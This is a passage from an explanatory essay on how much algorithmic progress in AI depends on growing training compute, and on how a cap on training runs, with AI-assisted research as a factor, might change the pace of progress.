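Barnett's count gives a small improvement the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure how much each innovation contributed. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

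Researchers removed common improvements from a small modern transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer itself, saved a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for changes they could not test well, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, which left most of the 22,000-fold saving unexplained.

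They then trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters to see whether the compute savings grew with scale. They found little sign of this for most improvements, but the transformer's savings over the LSTM, an older network design, did grow. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gives a factor of 352.

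Chinchilla scaling, like the transformer, saves more compute in larger runs, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate its gain in 2023 at a factor of 3.7. Together, the two innovations account for a factor of about 1,300, out of a total of about 3,360 that the researchers could reconstruct. Because gains from different methods multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of 1,300 is about 88 per cent of the logarithm of 3,360, so they attribute 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain to scale-dependent innovations.

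The 88 per cent figure is much less certain than the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The study's largest model had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the researchers had to extrapolate over a huge range to reach the scale of 2023 models. Better tuning of the LSTM at every size might also narrow the gap. However, the two changes still explained most of the gain when the researchers varied the measured difference between the curves by 25 per cent either way. The study included no experiments on training data and did not cover innovations after 2023.

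Other estimates of algorithmic progress assume that methods help equally at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. It notes that the rate might be faster for larger runs, but there was too little data to check. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, makes the same assumption. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, such estimates probably overstate how fast models would improve under a cap.

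### Cheap to find, valuable at scale

Barnett and Gundlach et al. can both be right, because a method found in small runs may bring most of its benefit in large ones. The transformer is the clearest example. Its inventors ran all their experiments on one machine with eight chips, which a cap as low as GPT-2's training compute would have allowed. But most of the benefit came years later, when developers trained much larger models.

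A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still let developers use the transformer's advantage at any size up to the limit, which is nearly 80 times the 2023 level in the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues. They would lose only the further advantage from larger runs.

A bigger problem for researchers would be a method that looks no better in small runs, or even worse, and becomes valuable only in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute could keep researchers from discovering such a method, as well as from using it. No one knows how common these methods are, since researchers usually drop an idea that fails in small tests.

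### What if compute stopped growing?

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show how a cap could stop progress altogether. Economists usually assume that AI capability, C, is the product of the quality of the algorithms, A, and the training compute, T:

C = A × T

Under this formula, better algorithms always help, even if compute never grows. The appendix contrasts it with an extreme case:

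C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Suppose T stays at 100, in arbitrary units. As A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Capability then stays at 10,000, which is T², however much further A rises. At A = 1,000, the usual formula would give 100,000.

The appendix also explains why a real cap might be less restrictive than this. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to keep building larger models. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as university laboratories already do. Economists call such a shift in research "directed technical change".

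Some evidence suggests that progress at small scale can be fast. Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, training time is not the same as FLOP, and some of the gain may come from using the chips more fully, which can't continue indefinitely.

A rough calculation can illustrate, though not forecast, how much scale-dependence could change the effect of a cap. Suppose governments cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, and that without the cap, better methods would cut the compute needed for a given result threefold every year. At that rate, the gain after three years would be 27-fold (3³), so a model trained at the cap would match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods.

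Suppose that half of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, would come only if runs kept growing. The cap would then reduce the gain from 27 to √27, or about 5.2. After three years, developers could match only what 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today, which is about what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025.

In general, if methods improve by a factor g each year and a share s of the logarithmic gain needs growing scale, the gain under the cap after t years is g^(t(1 − s)). With g = 3, the results are:

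| Share of gain that needs growing scale | Gain after three years | Years until a run at the cap matches 10²⁷ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27-fold | 6 |
| One quarter | 12-fold | 8 |
| One half | 5.2-fold | 13 |
| 88 per cent | 1.5-fold | 52 |

One half is a reasonable middle case. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues found yearly gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold in the largest runs. On a logarithmic scale, the small-scale gain is a little under half of the large-scale gain. But these rates and the 88 per cent figure both come from a period when compute was growing quickly, and researchers under a cap would probably choose different problems.

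The yearly rate is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimated tenfold gain per year for all stages of training combined. At that rate, developers would make a 1,000-fold gain in three years without a cap, and a 32-fold gain if the cap halved progress on a logarithmic scale.

### Would AI researchers weaken a cap?

If AI models could speed up research that needs only small runs, they would weaken a cap considerably. In the example where the cap removes half the gain, doubling the pace of the remaining progress would raise the three-year gain from 5.2-fold back to 27-fold.

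AI companies already use their models this way. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at Anthropic estimate its Claude models make them about four times as productive, though they think this is very likely too high. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. In July OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. These are the companies' own figures, and their researchers had no cap on training runs.

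A test by METR, which evaluates AI models, comes closer to research under a cap. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars, whereas the returns from paying human researchers fell much more slowly. This suggests that the agents mostly found the easy improvements, though their results come from a single run and newer models may do better.

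AI models can also save compute by predicting which experiments are worth finishing. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested how well language models could predict the rest of 682 real training runs from the first fifth of each run, its settings and its code. In a small trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose which run in each group to continue. This used at least a third less training compute than continuing whichever runs were ahead, and the results were almost as good as the best in each group.

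In another trial, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compared changes to the training code before the changes took effect. They correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs. But no method, including these models, could reliably predict which runs would fail.

When the models were given records of related runs, their errors in predicting loss curves fell by 39 per cent. Training records from before a cap would therefore remain useful, much as old test data do for weapons laboratories. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small open model on public records, and it predicted loss curves as well as the best large models.

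Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI research could keep accelerating with fixed training compute only if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Even the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic works out at only about 9 per cent per point. Below the threshold, AI models still speed up research, but progress gradually slows unless people or compute are added. The effect of each point seems to be growing, so research may yet cross the threshold. However, the calculation doesn't account for improvements that need larger runs. If there are many of these, it would be harder to keep progress accelerating under a cap.

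AI systems that do research need compute both to run and to carry out experiments. Economists have tried to measure how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but their results are inconclusive. A cap on the size of single runs would not create such a shortage, because a company could still carry out any number of smaller runs. A limit on total hardware would do more to slow AI-run research, since the AI systems and their experiments would have to share the same chips.
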